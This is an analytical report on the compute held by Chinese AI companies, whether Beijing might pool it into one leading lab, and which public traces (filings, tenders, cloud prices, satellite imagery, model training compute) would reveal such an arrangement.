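These numbers are rough, because the capacity includes ordinary servers and some companies have more AI chips per megawatt than others. The three largest companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, probably have a larger share of the AI chips than the table implies. Klotz, in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that they had accumulated about 1 million H20s by the spring of 2025. That is two-thirds of the H20s in ChinaTalk's count, but the three companies have just under half of the data-centre capacity.

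The start-ups have far less. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) finds Liang's comparison broadly reasonable for inference. The Huawei chips amount to roughly 10,000 H100e, and the 10,000 A100s in High-Flyer's old cluster add about 3,000. DeepSeek may also rent a lot of compute that nobody has counted. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

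### Ten, fifty and ninety percent

The next table shows what a leading lab would have with different shares of mainland China's compute. It compares two candidates for that lab, a start-up that already has 50,000 H100e (an assumed figure, to allow for rented chips) and ByteDance, with its implied 400,000.

| Share of mainland compute | Rated compute (H100e) | Multiple for the start-up | Multiple for ByteDance | Usable compute (H100e) | Compared with OpenAI, end of 2025 |
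|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180,000 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 100,000 | 6% |
| 50% | 900,000 | 18 | 2.3 | 510,000 | 29% |
| 90% | 1,620,000 | 32 | 4.1 | 920,000 | 53% |

The usable figures include two discounts. The first halves the rated performance of Chinese chips, which make up about half of the mainland total, because they appear to do less work than their ratings imply. According to World Journal, Goldman Sachs estimates that servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C chips produce between a sixth and a third as much text a day as Nvidia H800 servers. The 910B's rated speed is about a third of the H800's, and the 910C's is about three-quarters. Cunningham likewise estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as Huawei's 950DT, although its rated speed is only about five times as high.

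The second discount, which is a guess, removes a quarter of what remains to account for chips that are broken, too old or too scattered to be worth connecting. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, which make up about a quarter of the mainland total. But a patient lab might find a use for nearly all of them, since inference and small experiments can run almost anywhere.

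OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), with a 90 percent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Even if one Chinese lab had received 90 percent of mainland compute, it would probably have had less than OpenAI. American compute is not very concentrated either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had under 4 million of the world's 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, while Google alone owned about 5 million. If the United States also pooled its compute in response, China would be far behind again.

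Overseas capacity would change the result more than a better discount would. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of a million rented H100e would raise a 90 percent pool to about 2.5 million H100e before discounts, above OpenAI's total. But Beijing can't requisition those chips, and the American rule of November 2026 may take many of them away.

Even a 10 percent share would greatly help a start-up. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950-class chips (roughly 25,000 to 50,000 H100e), available for much of a year, could support a training programme on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's best models. A start-up with a 10 percent share, or 180,000 H100e, could run such a programme and still have most of its chips free for users and experiments. ByteDance, by contrast, would be worse off with 10 percent than it is now.

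With a larger share of mainland compute, the lab could train bigger models. If it got half and put a fifth of its usable chips into one training run for 90 days, at 40 percent of their rated speed, the run would use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 13 times Cunningham's estimate for K3, which is uncertain because Moonshot has not said how much text it trained the model on. The lab would also need most of those chips at one site or a few well-connected sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI.

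### What the rest of the country would lose

The rent would be affordable. At an assumed $2 an hour each, renting 900,000 H100e would cost about $16 billion a year, just over a quarter of the annual spending in the $295 billion plan that Bloomberg described. Interrupted services could be a bigger problem than the rent.

ChinaTalk's estimate of demand gives some idea of which services would be at risk. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously, which requires about 431,000 installed to allow for quiet hours and reserves. Business software that calls AI models is the largest use, at 50,000, and recommendation systems use 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial systems use perhaps 45,000, the figure in which ChinaTalk has least confidence. About 300 million occasional chatbot users need only 1,000 in total, so restricting casual use would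 free little compute.

If one lab took 90 percent of mainland compute, only 180,000 H100e would remain for existing services, which ChinaTalk estimated need 431,000. More than half of those services would have to stop or move abroad. If the lab took half, the rest would be enough by that estimate. But demand has grown quickly since then, and if it has only doubled, inference would need about 860,000, nearly all of the remaining half. ChinaTalk also assumed that only a fifth of China's AI chips are working at any moment, which is hard to reconcile with the current shortage unless most of the idle chips are in the wrong places or run the wrong software.

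Some of the affected customers would be powerful. Alibaba's own chips serve more than 400 cloud customers, including the state power company State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker XPeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*. Chinese AI start-ups also rent computing power from Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Epoch AI, which drew on the start-ups' job advertisements. Reassigning Alibaba's chips to DeepSeek could therefore leave Moonshot without the capacity to train its next model.

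The damage to private investment might last longer. SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to invest about $100 billion in 2026, up from $35 billion in 2024, World Journal reports. The total could be higher, because ByteDance alone planned to spend up to $70 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. If fear of losing their chips made the four companies invest a fifth less, they would spend at least $20 billion less a year, which is more than the annual rent for half of the country's chips. ByteDance could cut back especially fast, because it leases almost all of its data-centre space. The state could limit the damage by guaranteeing to pay for capacity it took, as it did for surplus masks in 2020.

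Concentration would also mean fewer independent attempts at hard research problems. If five labs each had an independent 20 percent chance of making an important discovery, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67 percent. A single lab with all their compute would need that same chance to do as well. The real advantage of having several labs is smaller, because Chinese labs copy one another's published methods and one large lab can try several ideas. But officials choosing which lab gets the compute can miss good candidates. Few ministries would have picked Meituan, a food-delivery company, yet it says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, which Cunningham considers technically feasible.

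A single lab would also be an easier target. Foreign spies would know whose models to steal, and DeepSeek, an obvious candidate for the role, failed to keep a meeting with its investors private. Washington would know which company to cut off from American chips and software. A fire or power failure at the lab's main site could delay the whole national effort.

### Why Beijing might pool

The AI Futures Project's argument for concentrating scarce compute becomes more persuasive as the gap with the United States grows. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, scientists from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking the top American ones within three to five years, and they named compute as a main obstacle. People who run AI labs have an interest in asking for more chips,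 but their complaint is consistent with every estimate of China's compute.

The American rule on remote access has made the shortage worse. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, relaying a Reuters report from early December, says Zhipu had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that losing overseas capacity could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. If the big companies all turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers at once, officials will have more disputes over chips to settle and more chances to favour one lab.

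A security shock could quickly change the politics of pooling compute. If an American model broke into Chinese banks or power stations, China's leaders might decide that getting an equivalent mattered more than almost anything else. ChinaTalk's scenario in which Zhipu receives other companies' compute starts from similar concerns about hacking. ByteDance seems more likely to accept a large loss of capacity after an attack than during an ordinary commercial race.

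The Party also has a tradition of national mobilisation. In the 1950s and 1960s, the state assigned scientists and factories from across the country to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. Xi Jinping invoked this tradition in April 2025, when he told the Politburo to use the advantages of a "new whole-nation system" to develop AI. In October 2025, the Central Committee's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in key technologies. The list of these technologies began with chips and machine tools and did not include AI models.

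### Why it might not

In the same April speech, Xi told officials to focus on applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 turned this into targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in fields such as research, manufacturing, healthcare and government. The policy also supports very large computing clusters, but it calls for computing power that is cheap, easy to use and widely available. Officials would struggle to meet those goals if they gave half of the country's chips to one developer.

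The October 2025 recommendations and the 2026 plans for a national computing market follow the same approach. The recommendations call for the country to lead in applying AI to industry, and also for breakthroughs in basic theory and an efficient supply of compute. These texts cannot rule out a secret project, but thousands of officials learn from them what to fund and how their superiors will judge them. They are therefore better evidence about ordinary policy than about what the leadership would do in a crisis.

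Fortune (2026) argues that China is trying to make AI useful across its economy rather than to build the most advanced model first. Fortune China (2026) describes the goal as a "token economy" of cheap open models in everyday use. It reports that, by official figures, China's use of AI models has grown from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 140 trillion. That growth gives many companies and their customers a stake in how compute is now divided. But Fortune attributes the companies' strategy partly to scarce chips and capital, so they may have chosen it because they had no better option. Beijing might still want the most advanced model if pooling made one possible.

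Provincial competition makes pooling harder. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The following month, Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, warned against disorderly competition in AI and encouraged provinces to build on their own strengths. The central government's answer to duplicate projects has been to have provinces specialise, but this still leaves each with its own industry and officials who want to defend it.

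Beijing could also argue that having several rival labs is already working. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of AI development, citing recent models from Zhipu and Moonshot, and ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has 345 million monthly users. Private investors are paying for much of this. Zhipu and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot's latest funding round raised $3.5 billion. The success may be fragile if, as DePue claims, some of the best models depended on Nvidia chips that Washington is now trying to stop China from getting.

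For now, the case against large-scale pooling is stronger. A start-up could get most of what it needs for a K3-scale programme from a small share of national compute, and Beijing could supply that without taking anyone's chips. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have more than three times the rated compute of the 10 percent share, and new state clusters could provide more. Raising the share from 10 percent to 50 would mean taking capacity from companies that are already producing good models. Beijing would probably do that only if it thought a much larger model was worth the disruption.

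### What should change an observer's mind

Several events would make that judgement by Beijing more or less likely.

| Event | How it should change the estimate |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese models fall more than a year behind and stay there | Pooling becomes more likely, though Beijing might instead give up the race and concentrate on applications |
| A foreign AI system does serious damage inside China | Much more likely, especially for a lab that works on cyber defence |
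| A central document sets a deadline for AGI and makes one organisation responsible | Much more likely, because officials would then need a way to supply it |
| China mobilises for a war | The state gains the legal means, but the armed forces may want the chips for themselves |
| Several labs keep releasing strong models trained on Chinese chips | Less likely, because competition would be working without American hardware |
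| Washington lets Chinese companies keep most of their overseas capacity | Less likely, because the shortage would ease |

A single late model should do little to change the view that Beijing prefers competition, since labs miss deadlines for many reasons. A serious test would come if Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek all stalled through 2027 while American models kept improving. Even then, the leadership could respond by buying more chips for all three.

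A speech that praises the whole-nation system is also weak evidence, because Chinese leaders use the phrase for many technologies. It would be stronger evidence if the next revision of AI Plus dropped its adoption targets, or gave them less weight than a target for the country's most capable model. Officials would then have a reason to accept worse service for ordinary users. The opposite change, such as a new target for giving small companies cheap computing power, would make a large pool harder to justify even if the gap with the United States grew.

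## Traces that each kind of allocation would leave

Moving the work of tens of thousands of chips from one company to another would affect contracts, accounts, prices and eventually the AI models, even if the order was a minister's phone call to Alibaba that left no record. Outsiders could notice some of these effects the same day and others only after a year, but nearly all of them can also have ordinary business causes. Satellite images give the best public estimates of how many chips a site holds, but they don't show whose models the chips are running, which matters most for pooling.

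### Approvals, tenders and job advertisements

The first document about a new state data centre is usually a project approval. Large data centres in China now need central approval before construction begins, according to BloombergNEF research reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia. The central government therefore knows a large site's location, investor and planned size long before the chips arrive. Outsiders can learn these details if an agency or a city publishes the approval. But approvals seldom name the AI developer that will use the site, and some investors never build what they announced.

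Tenders give more detail about the hardware. In July 2025, a firm belonging to the Binhai county government in Jiangsu asked for 48 servers with 384 Nvidia H200s by the end of the year, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Washington did not yet allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, so the tender showed only what the county wanted. An award notice is better evidence of what a buyer can get because it names a supplier and a price.

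A public agency that rents a computing cluster normally has to publish a tender, while a private lab that rents from Alibaba does not. Chinese procurement rules also require advance notice of most large purchases made without competitive bidding. The best documentary evidence of state-provided capacity would be a notice that an agency is renting a whole cluster for a named lab. If the agency left out the name or classified the purchase, only the people involved would know that the state had provided the lab with capacity.

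Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) shows how much researchers can learn from Chinese documents. Strider sells intelligence on foreign companies, and SCSP is an American organisation that works on technology competition. They identified 207 Chinese AI data centres, of which 106 were operating, and 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers. The capacity total, more than 750 EFLOPS, is less useful because over half of it belonged to sites that were not yet running, and the researchers often could not tell whether a figure referred to 16-bit or 32-bit operations. The study also focuses heavily on military ties. Its list of owners could help an observer notice when a site changes owners, but it does not show who rents the computing power.

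Subsidy records would give more direct evidence of who uses the computing power. Shanghai's voucher policy covers 10 percent of the rent for companies that train large models on computing power in the city, according to Strider and SCSP. If Shanghai published the recipients and amounts, a reader could estimate each company's rent, since a payment of 10 million yuan would imply 100 million yuan of rent. The payment alone would not show that the company had rented more computing power than it would have without the subsidy.

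Regulations are public as soon as the government issues them, but they rarely name a company. Most of what outsiders know about chip approvals came from leaks. A rule allowing a national platform to run jobs on private clusters without the owners' consent would be strong evidence of preparations for directed sharing. Official speeches are easier to find but much weaker evidence.

Job advertisements can appear within days of a decision, and Epoch AI has used them to identify which clouds Chinese start-ups rent. If DeepSeek began advertising for engineers who knew Alibaba's cluster software, it would probably have gained access to an Alibaba cluster, but it might be renting it. Under a single national project, several rival labs might stop hiring researchers at about the same time while a new organisation advertised similar jobs. A downturn in AI investment could also stop the hiring, but it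 would not explain the new organisation.

### What listed companies have to report

Some of the main owners of Chinese compute must publish accounts under stock exchange rules. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in New York and Hong Kong. Foreign companies listed in the United States file an annual report called Form 20-F within four months of the end of their financial year, and publish quarterly results on Form 6-K. Companies listed in Hong Kong must announce annual results within three months and half-year results within two.

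| Companies | Where to look | Lines to read |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Form 20-F, Form 6-K and Hong Kong annual report | Cloud revenue from outside customers, capital spending, depreciation |
| Baidu | Form 20-F, Form 6-K and Hong Kong annual report | AI cloud revenue, impairment of long-lived assets, related-party transactions |
| Tencent | Hong Kong annual, interim and quarterly results | Revenue from business services, capital spending, future commitments |
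| Zhipu and MiniMax | Hong Kong prospectuses, annual and interim reports | Computing costs, government grants, share of purchases from the five largest suppliers |
| China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom | Hong Kong and Shanghai annual and interim reports | Spending on computing power, cloud revenue, connected transactions |
| GDS and VNET, which lease out data-centre space | Form 20-F and Form 6-K | Capacity in use, capacity under contract, share of revenue from the largest customers |

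ByteDance, Huawei, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not publicly listed, so the accounts of listed companies leave out the largest private owner of computing power and some of the most likely candidates for a leading lab. ByteDance's leases can still appear in the accounts of the companies it leases from.

Directed sharing could be hard to find even in Alibaba's accounts. Suppose Alibaba gave another lab free use of 50,000 H100e that it would have rented out for $2 an hour each. It would lose about $220 million of revenue a quarter, or about 4 percent of the roughly $5.6 billion its cloud business took in during the third quarter of 2025. Sales to other customers could easily grow enough to hide the loss. With 500,000 H100e, the loss would be about 40 percent, but Alibaba probably has fewer than that on the mainland.

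If a secret state order stopped Alibaba from renting out chips it was still paying for, its depreciation would rise faster than its revenue from outside customers. But the same pattern could appear if Alibaba moved the chips to its own Qwen models. Slower growth could also result from a chip shortage, which Tencent's managers told investors in 2025 had held back its cloud revenue and capital spending.

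An impairment, in which a company writes down the value of an asset, is just as ambiguous. Baidu wrote down about 16 billion yuan of infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025 and said that some of it no longer met standards of computing efficiency. A company that lost control of a working cluster might also have to write it down. The explanation in the notes to the accounts would be better evidence of the cause than the amount, particularly if the equipment was new.

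Related-party sales are deals with a company's owners, managers or sister companies. Hong Kong's rules on "connected transactions" often require details of such deals, which is why SMIC's purchases from the Big Fund are well documented. But international accounting rules let state-controlled companies disclose much less about their dealings with one another, so China Telecom could rent capacity cheaply to a state laboratory without giving the price in its annual report.

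Comparing the risk factors in Alibaba's Form 20-F from year to year could reveal a new warning that officials might require the company to supply computing power to other companies. Such a warning could be a sign of pooling, although lawyers also add warnings about things that never happen. If Chinese officials classified an actual order as a state secret, Alibaba might not be able to disclose it.

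Suppliers' accounts can help an observer detect steered chip supply, but explaining a change in sales also requires the dates of US and Chinese government decisions. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* points out that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025. Nvidia sold about $650 million of them outside China in the same quarter. Washington had restricted sales to China since April, and Chinese officials summoned Nvidia about the chip only after the quarter had ended, which suggests that the US restrictions, not a Chinese boycott, stopped the sales.

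### Prices and customers who lose their servers

Market traces are the quickest to see. If directed sharing took a lot of capacity off the market, rents would rise and new customers would face limits or waiting lists. Any customer can see a change to a cloud company's price list the same day it is made, and a customer who loses a cluster knows immediately.

A popular new model can also force a company to limit its service, even if officials haven't taken any of its chips. For almost three weeks in February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its developer service because it had too few servers to meet demand. Power cuts, expiring leases and the new American rule on remote access could all lead companies to announce similar limits.

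The location and type of the affected chips can narrow down the cause. The American rule should first affect Chinese customers who rent Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia. Directed sharing could also raise prices for Huawei chips on the mainland, which the rule wouldn't do directly. But companies that lose capacity abroad might rush to rent Huawei chips at home, so this difference would fade within weeks or months.

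Grey-market prices mostly measure scarcity. The tripling in the price of an H200 server by October 2026 could reflect Beijing's import limits, American action against smugglers or higher demand. Knowing who was selling would be more useful. If a company with an import permit resold its chips to a lab without a permit, officials would have decided who could import the chips but not who used them.

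Cancelled contracts are the best market evidence of directed sharing. A single cancellation would be weak evidence, but if Alibaba, Tencent and a state telecom operator all ended contracts in the same week, with similar wording and no offer of another site, it would be much more plausible that they had received the same instruction. The customers would know first, and the public would find out only if someone complained, sued or talked to a journalist, which many Chinese companies would be reluctant to do.

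### What satellites can see

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because their chips produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be just as large, but it doesn't need all three. In China, the substation is often inside a building, but the cables still run out of it.

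Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings, but to count fans, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less. Analysts can follow construction for a year or two before a site opens and check official claims against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a company in the United Arab Emirates that announced in April 2025 that a data centre's steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the builders had not finished the foundations.

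A finished building may still contain few working chips. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one building was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but did not open until about May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Analysts judged that it was running because the satellite picture showed cars parked outside and small smears of colour over the fans, caused by the fans moving while the picture was taken.

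### From megawatts to chips at Horinger

Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger shows how an image becomes a number of chips.

1. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and compare them with hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat they can remove. They then allow for heat from lighting and power supplies. Four buildings at Horinger have enough cooling for about 286 MW of computing equipment, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.
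2. Officials say that about 76 percent of the racks in the wider Horinger New Area are occupied, so Epoch AI reduces the capacity by about a quarter. For the three buildings that were running by August 2026, this leaves 170 MW.
3. A chip needs power for itself and for its share of the memory, networking and other equipment. Epoch AI's totals imply about 1.5 kW for each chip at Horinger. Dividing 170,000 kW by 1.5 kW gives about 113,000 chips.
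4. Epoch AI infers the types of chip from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened. Its estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At an average of about 0.72 H100e each, they equal 81,000 H100e.

Epoch AI says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For Horinger, that gives a range of 121 to 238 MW. If everything else in the estimate is right, the site has between 58,000 and 113,000 H100e.

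The other assumptions could matter as much. If Huawei had filled every rack, the central estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e. If the buildings contained Nvidia's latest chips, which Xataka describes as about 2.5 times as efficient, the same power could support around 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI's record also somewhat overstates the accuracy of its cooling model, because its researchers adjusted the model using some of the sites on which they measured its errors.

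Some independent figures support the estimate. The 286 MW of cooling at Horinger falls between the 230 MW that the backup generators can supply and the 304 MW that the substation can. Officials put all AI compute in the Horinger New Area at 146 EFLOPS, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 147,000 H100s, and Huawei's campus would account for just over half, a plausible share for the largest campus in an area with 62 projects at various stages.

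These estimates are good enough for detecting a project on the scale of AI 2027's Centralized Development Zone. A million Ascend 910Cs would need about 1.5 GW, nearly nine times the current power of Huawei's Horinger site. The same chips would be much harder to detect if they were spread across 30 ordinary-looking buildings. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and says it can miss sites below 100 MW.

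### Why images don't show the user

If Huawei switched a data centre's chips from a bank to DeepSeek overnight, nothing outside the building would have to change. The cooling towers look the same whether Huawei or a customer is using the chips, and customers connect over fibre and may never visit. ABC Color reports that, according to local officials, more than 80 percent of Horinger's computing power serves Beijing, 400 km away.

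The Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, is a good example. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes an Al Jazeera satellite investigation that followed the site from farmland in July 2025 to a working data centre about 15 months later. The energy company Envision is building it for two internet companies, which Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* does not name. Tom's Hardware puts the first phase at 120 MW and Lebanon24 at nearly 200 MW, perhaps because one figure counts only the computing equipment.

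A visit can provide some of the missing information. CNN's reporters saw the names of Huawei, the video platform Kuaishou and the data-centre company VNET on buildings in Ulanqab, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. But VNET rents space to others, so its name on a building does not show who uses the computers inside.

Even in the United States, where companies disclose much more, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind only as the "speculative" user of a data centre that Google owns. In China, a cloud company knows its customers, and the government can ask it for a list of them. ChinaTalk argues that Washington would need a similar customer check to know how Chinese companies are using American chips.

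Electricity use gives a little more information. A large training run can make a site's power demand rise and fall sharply as thousands of chips switch together between calculating and exchanging data. The local grid company might notice this and infer that someone was training a big model, but it would not know whose. Outsiders seldom see the power readings for a single building.

### Bloomberg's investigation in Xinjiang and Qinghai

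In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* found that companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in western China. The US government had not licensed any company to sell those chips to China. Bloomberg's reporters analysed investment approvals, tenders and company filings, then visited Yiwu county in Xinjiang, where the largest projects were under construction.

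The documents were unusually specific. In late 2024, local authorities had approved 39 projects in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, which together needed more than 14,000 servers. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 70 percent of the chips, or 80,500 H100s and H200s, were to go to one compound in Yiwu. The energy company Nyocor planned 625 servers with 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that by June 2025, at least seven projects were under construction or had won contracts for computing services.

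The reporters then tried to find out whether the companies could get the chips. The documents did not explain how. Two former senior Biden administration officials thought China had about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in all, less than a quarter of the planned number. People familiar with American smuggling investigations had not heard of the Xinjiang projects and knew of no network that could deliver more than 100,000 chips to one place. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled. Officials in Xinjiang and Beijing did not explain the plans either.

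Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed the chips or could do so. Some retellings left out that caveat. Asia Business Daily's headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, presented the plan as already achieved, although the article itself questioned whether China could get the chips.

The units also caused a smaller problem. Xinjiang's government said it had already built a data centre with 24,000 petaflops, which Tom's Hardware equates to about 12,000 H100s. That is right for 8-bit operations, but if the figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese totals often do, the equivalent is about 24,000 H100s. This twofold difference is larger than the usual error in Epoch AI's satellite estimates.

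Satellite images of the cooling equipment at Yiwu would be a good way to check whether all 80,500 chips could be running there. At the H100's rated power of 700 watts, and with Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment, that many chips would need about 100 MW. If the images showed far less cooling than that load requires, the operators could not be running all of them there. Enough cooling would not prove that they were, because the buildings might still be half empty or full of Huawei chips.

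The investigation found planned hardware and owners but no confirmed users, which is its main limit as evidence of pooling. The complex in Yiwu could train large models for a company such as DeepSeek, as Bloomberg suggested, or hundreds of customers could rent a few servers each. The approvals and tenders would also look much the same whether local governments were competing for investment or following a national plan to supply one lab.

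### Signs in the models

A leading lab that received a lot of extra compute would probably train a larger model, though outsiders might not see the result for a year. They can estimate the training compute if the lab publishes two numbers. The usual approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters (those used to process each token) on 40 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. About 7,800 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit rating could do this in 90 days. DeepSeek could manage that with its known stock, which is equivalent to about 13,000 H100s. A run ten times as large would need about 78,000 H100s to finish in the same time, so DeepSeek would have needed chips beyond its known stock. The calculation can't show whether it bought them, rented them or received them from the state.

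Rapid growth in training compute is also normal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A lab can improve its models without much more compute by using better training data or training them on a rival's outputs.

DeepSeek already has a commercial route to much more computing power. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of roughly 1 GW in Ulanqab that could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. If DeepSeek released a much larger model later in 2028, it might not have needed chips belonging to any other AI company. Officials could still have helped by moving DeepSeek up Huawei's queue, which would be steered chip supply.

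One lab moving ahead while several others stalled would be more suspicious, but the American rule on remote access could cause that too. The rule would slow labs that rent Nvidia chips abroad but not a lab with its own chips in China. An observer would have to check whether the stalled labs had lost capacity at home or abroad.

Technical papers sometimes name the hardware used to train a model. In 2021, Baidu and the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory presented a model with 260 billion parameters that they had trained partly on the laboratory's Ascend chips. Papers on other models trained with state-provided computing power might carry similar credits. But *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an analysis by Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models. Zhipu was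 the only notable lab whose training documents mentioned Ascend chips, although several news outlets had reported that DeepSeek used them too.

If a paper credited clusters from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance for one DeepSeek model, the arrangement would be hard to explain as ordinary business unless DeepSeek had rented from all three. It would look much more like a single national project if researchers from those companies had also co-written the paper and the companies had stopped releasing large models of their own. A lab under secrecy orders would not publish such a paper, and the only public signs might be accounts from former employees, job changes on professional websites and sudden gaps in publication.

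### Matching traces to arrangements

The most distinctive traces combine a gain for one company with a loss or refusal for another. The times in the table are rough and assume nobody keeps the arrangement secret.

| Arrangement | Most distinctive trace | Who sees it first | When outsiders could learn of it | Ordinary cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered chip supply | Companies with similar orders receive very different import approvals or deliveries | Buyers, chipmakers and customs | Days, through a leak; months, through suppliers' accounts | American licences or the chipmaker's own choice of customers |
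| Spare-capacity trading | Many owners list idle chips on a state platform, and many customers buy short jobs | Platform users | The same day | A private cloud company reselling capacity |
| State-provided capacity | A procurement notice or subsidy list gives one lab cheap or priority use of a state-owned cluster | The agency, the operator and the lab | Weeks to months | The lab pays the usual price |
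| Directed sharing | Several private clouds cut off paying customers at once, and one lab gains compute without a matching purchase | The customers who lose their servers | Days for the cancellations; up to a year for the lab's gain | Clouds moving chips to their own models |
| Single national project | Rival labs stop separate hiring and large releases, and their staff and clusters appear behind one model | Employees and recruiters | Months to more than a year | A merger, or several labs running out of money |

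## Telling state direction from ordinary business

A cancelled cloud contract or a sudden improvement in one lab's models is evidence of state direction only if it would be less likely without state direction. Commercial rental, mergers, price wars and the chip shortage can all lead to the same events, and in late 2026 the shortage alone explains many of them. There seems to be no English-language report since 2025 that Chinese officials asked a private company to give computing capacity to a rival developer.

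### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. An observation can fit a claim perfectly and still have a ratio of 1 if it fits the alternatives equally well.

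Suppose a large cloud company ends several customers' contracts and takes its servers back. With made-up numbers, an observer might give this a 60 percent chance in a year when officials are making companies share computing power. If officials aren't doing so, the chance might be 30 percent during a severe chip shortage, when the company wants the servers for its own models, and 5 percent in a normal year. If the observer doesn't know the state of the market and thinks a shortage is 40 percent likely, the chance without forced sharing is 15 percent (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5), so the cancellations are four times as likely with forced sharing as without it. If the observer knows there is a shortage, they are only twice as likely.

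Chinese AI companies are now severely short of computing power. Eastmoney's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026) reports that Tencent's president told investors the company was struggling both to rent compute and to build its own. Alibaba's chief executive expects the shortage to last another two years. Tencent is closing some loss-making businesses to pay for chips, and an observer who saw only the closures might think officials had taken its servers.

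### What rivals do without being told

Chinese AI developers routinely use chips that belong to someone else. An industry expert cited by Eastmoney estimates that ByteDance rents 60 to 70 percent of its compute, even though it owns a huge number of chips. ByteDance and Alibaba are the biggest customers of the same data centre in Qingyang, and DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model mostly on rented Nvidia H200s. Finding a lab training on another company's cluster would therefore be very weak evidence of state direction, with a likelihood ratio barely above 1, unless the lab was paying far less than other customers.

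Rivals also run one another's models. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their clouds the same day, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). DeepSeek publishes its models for others to use, and the two companies were selling their own customers access to V4. DeepSeek got no extra chips for research from this, though it might look as if its competitors were lending it theirs. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were meanwhile all trying to order more chips from Huawei.

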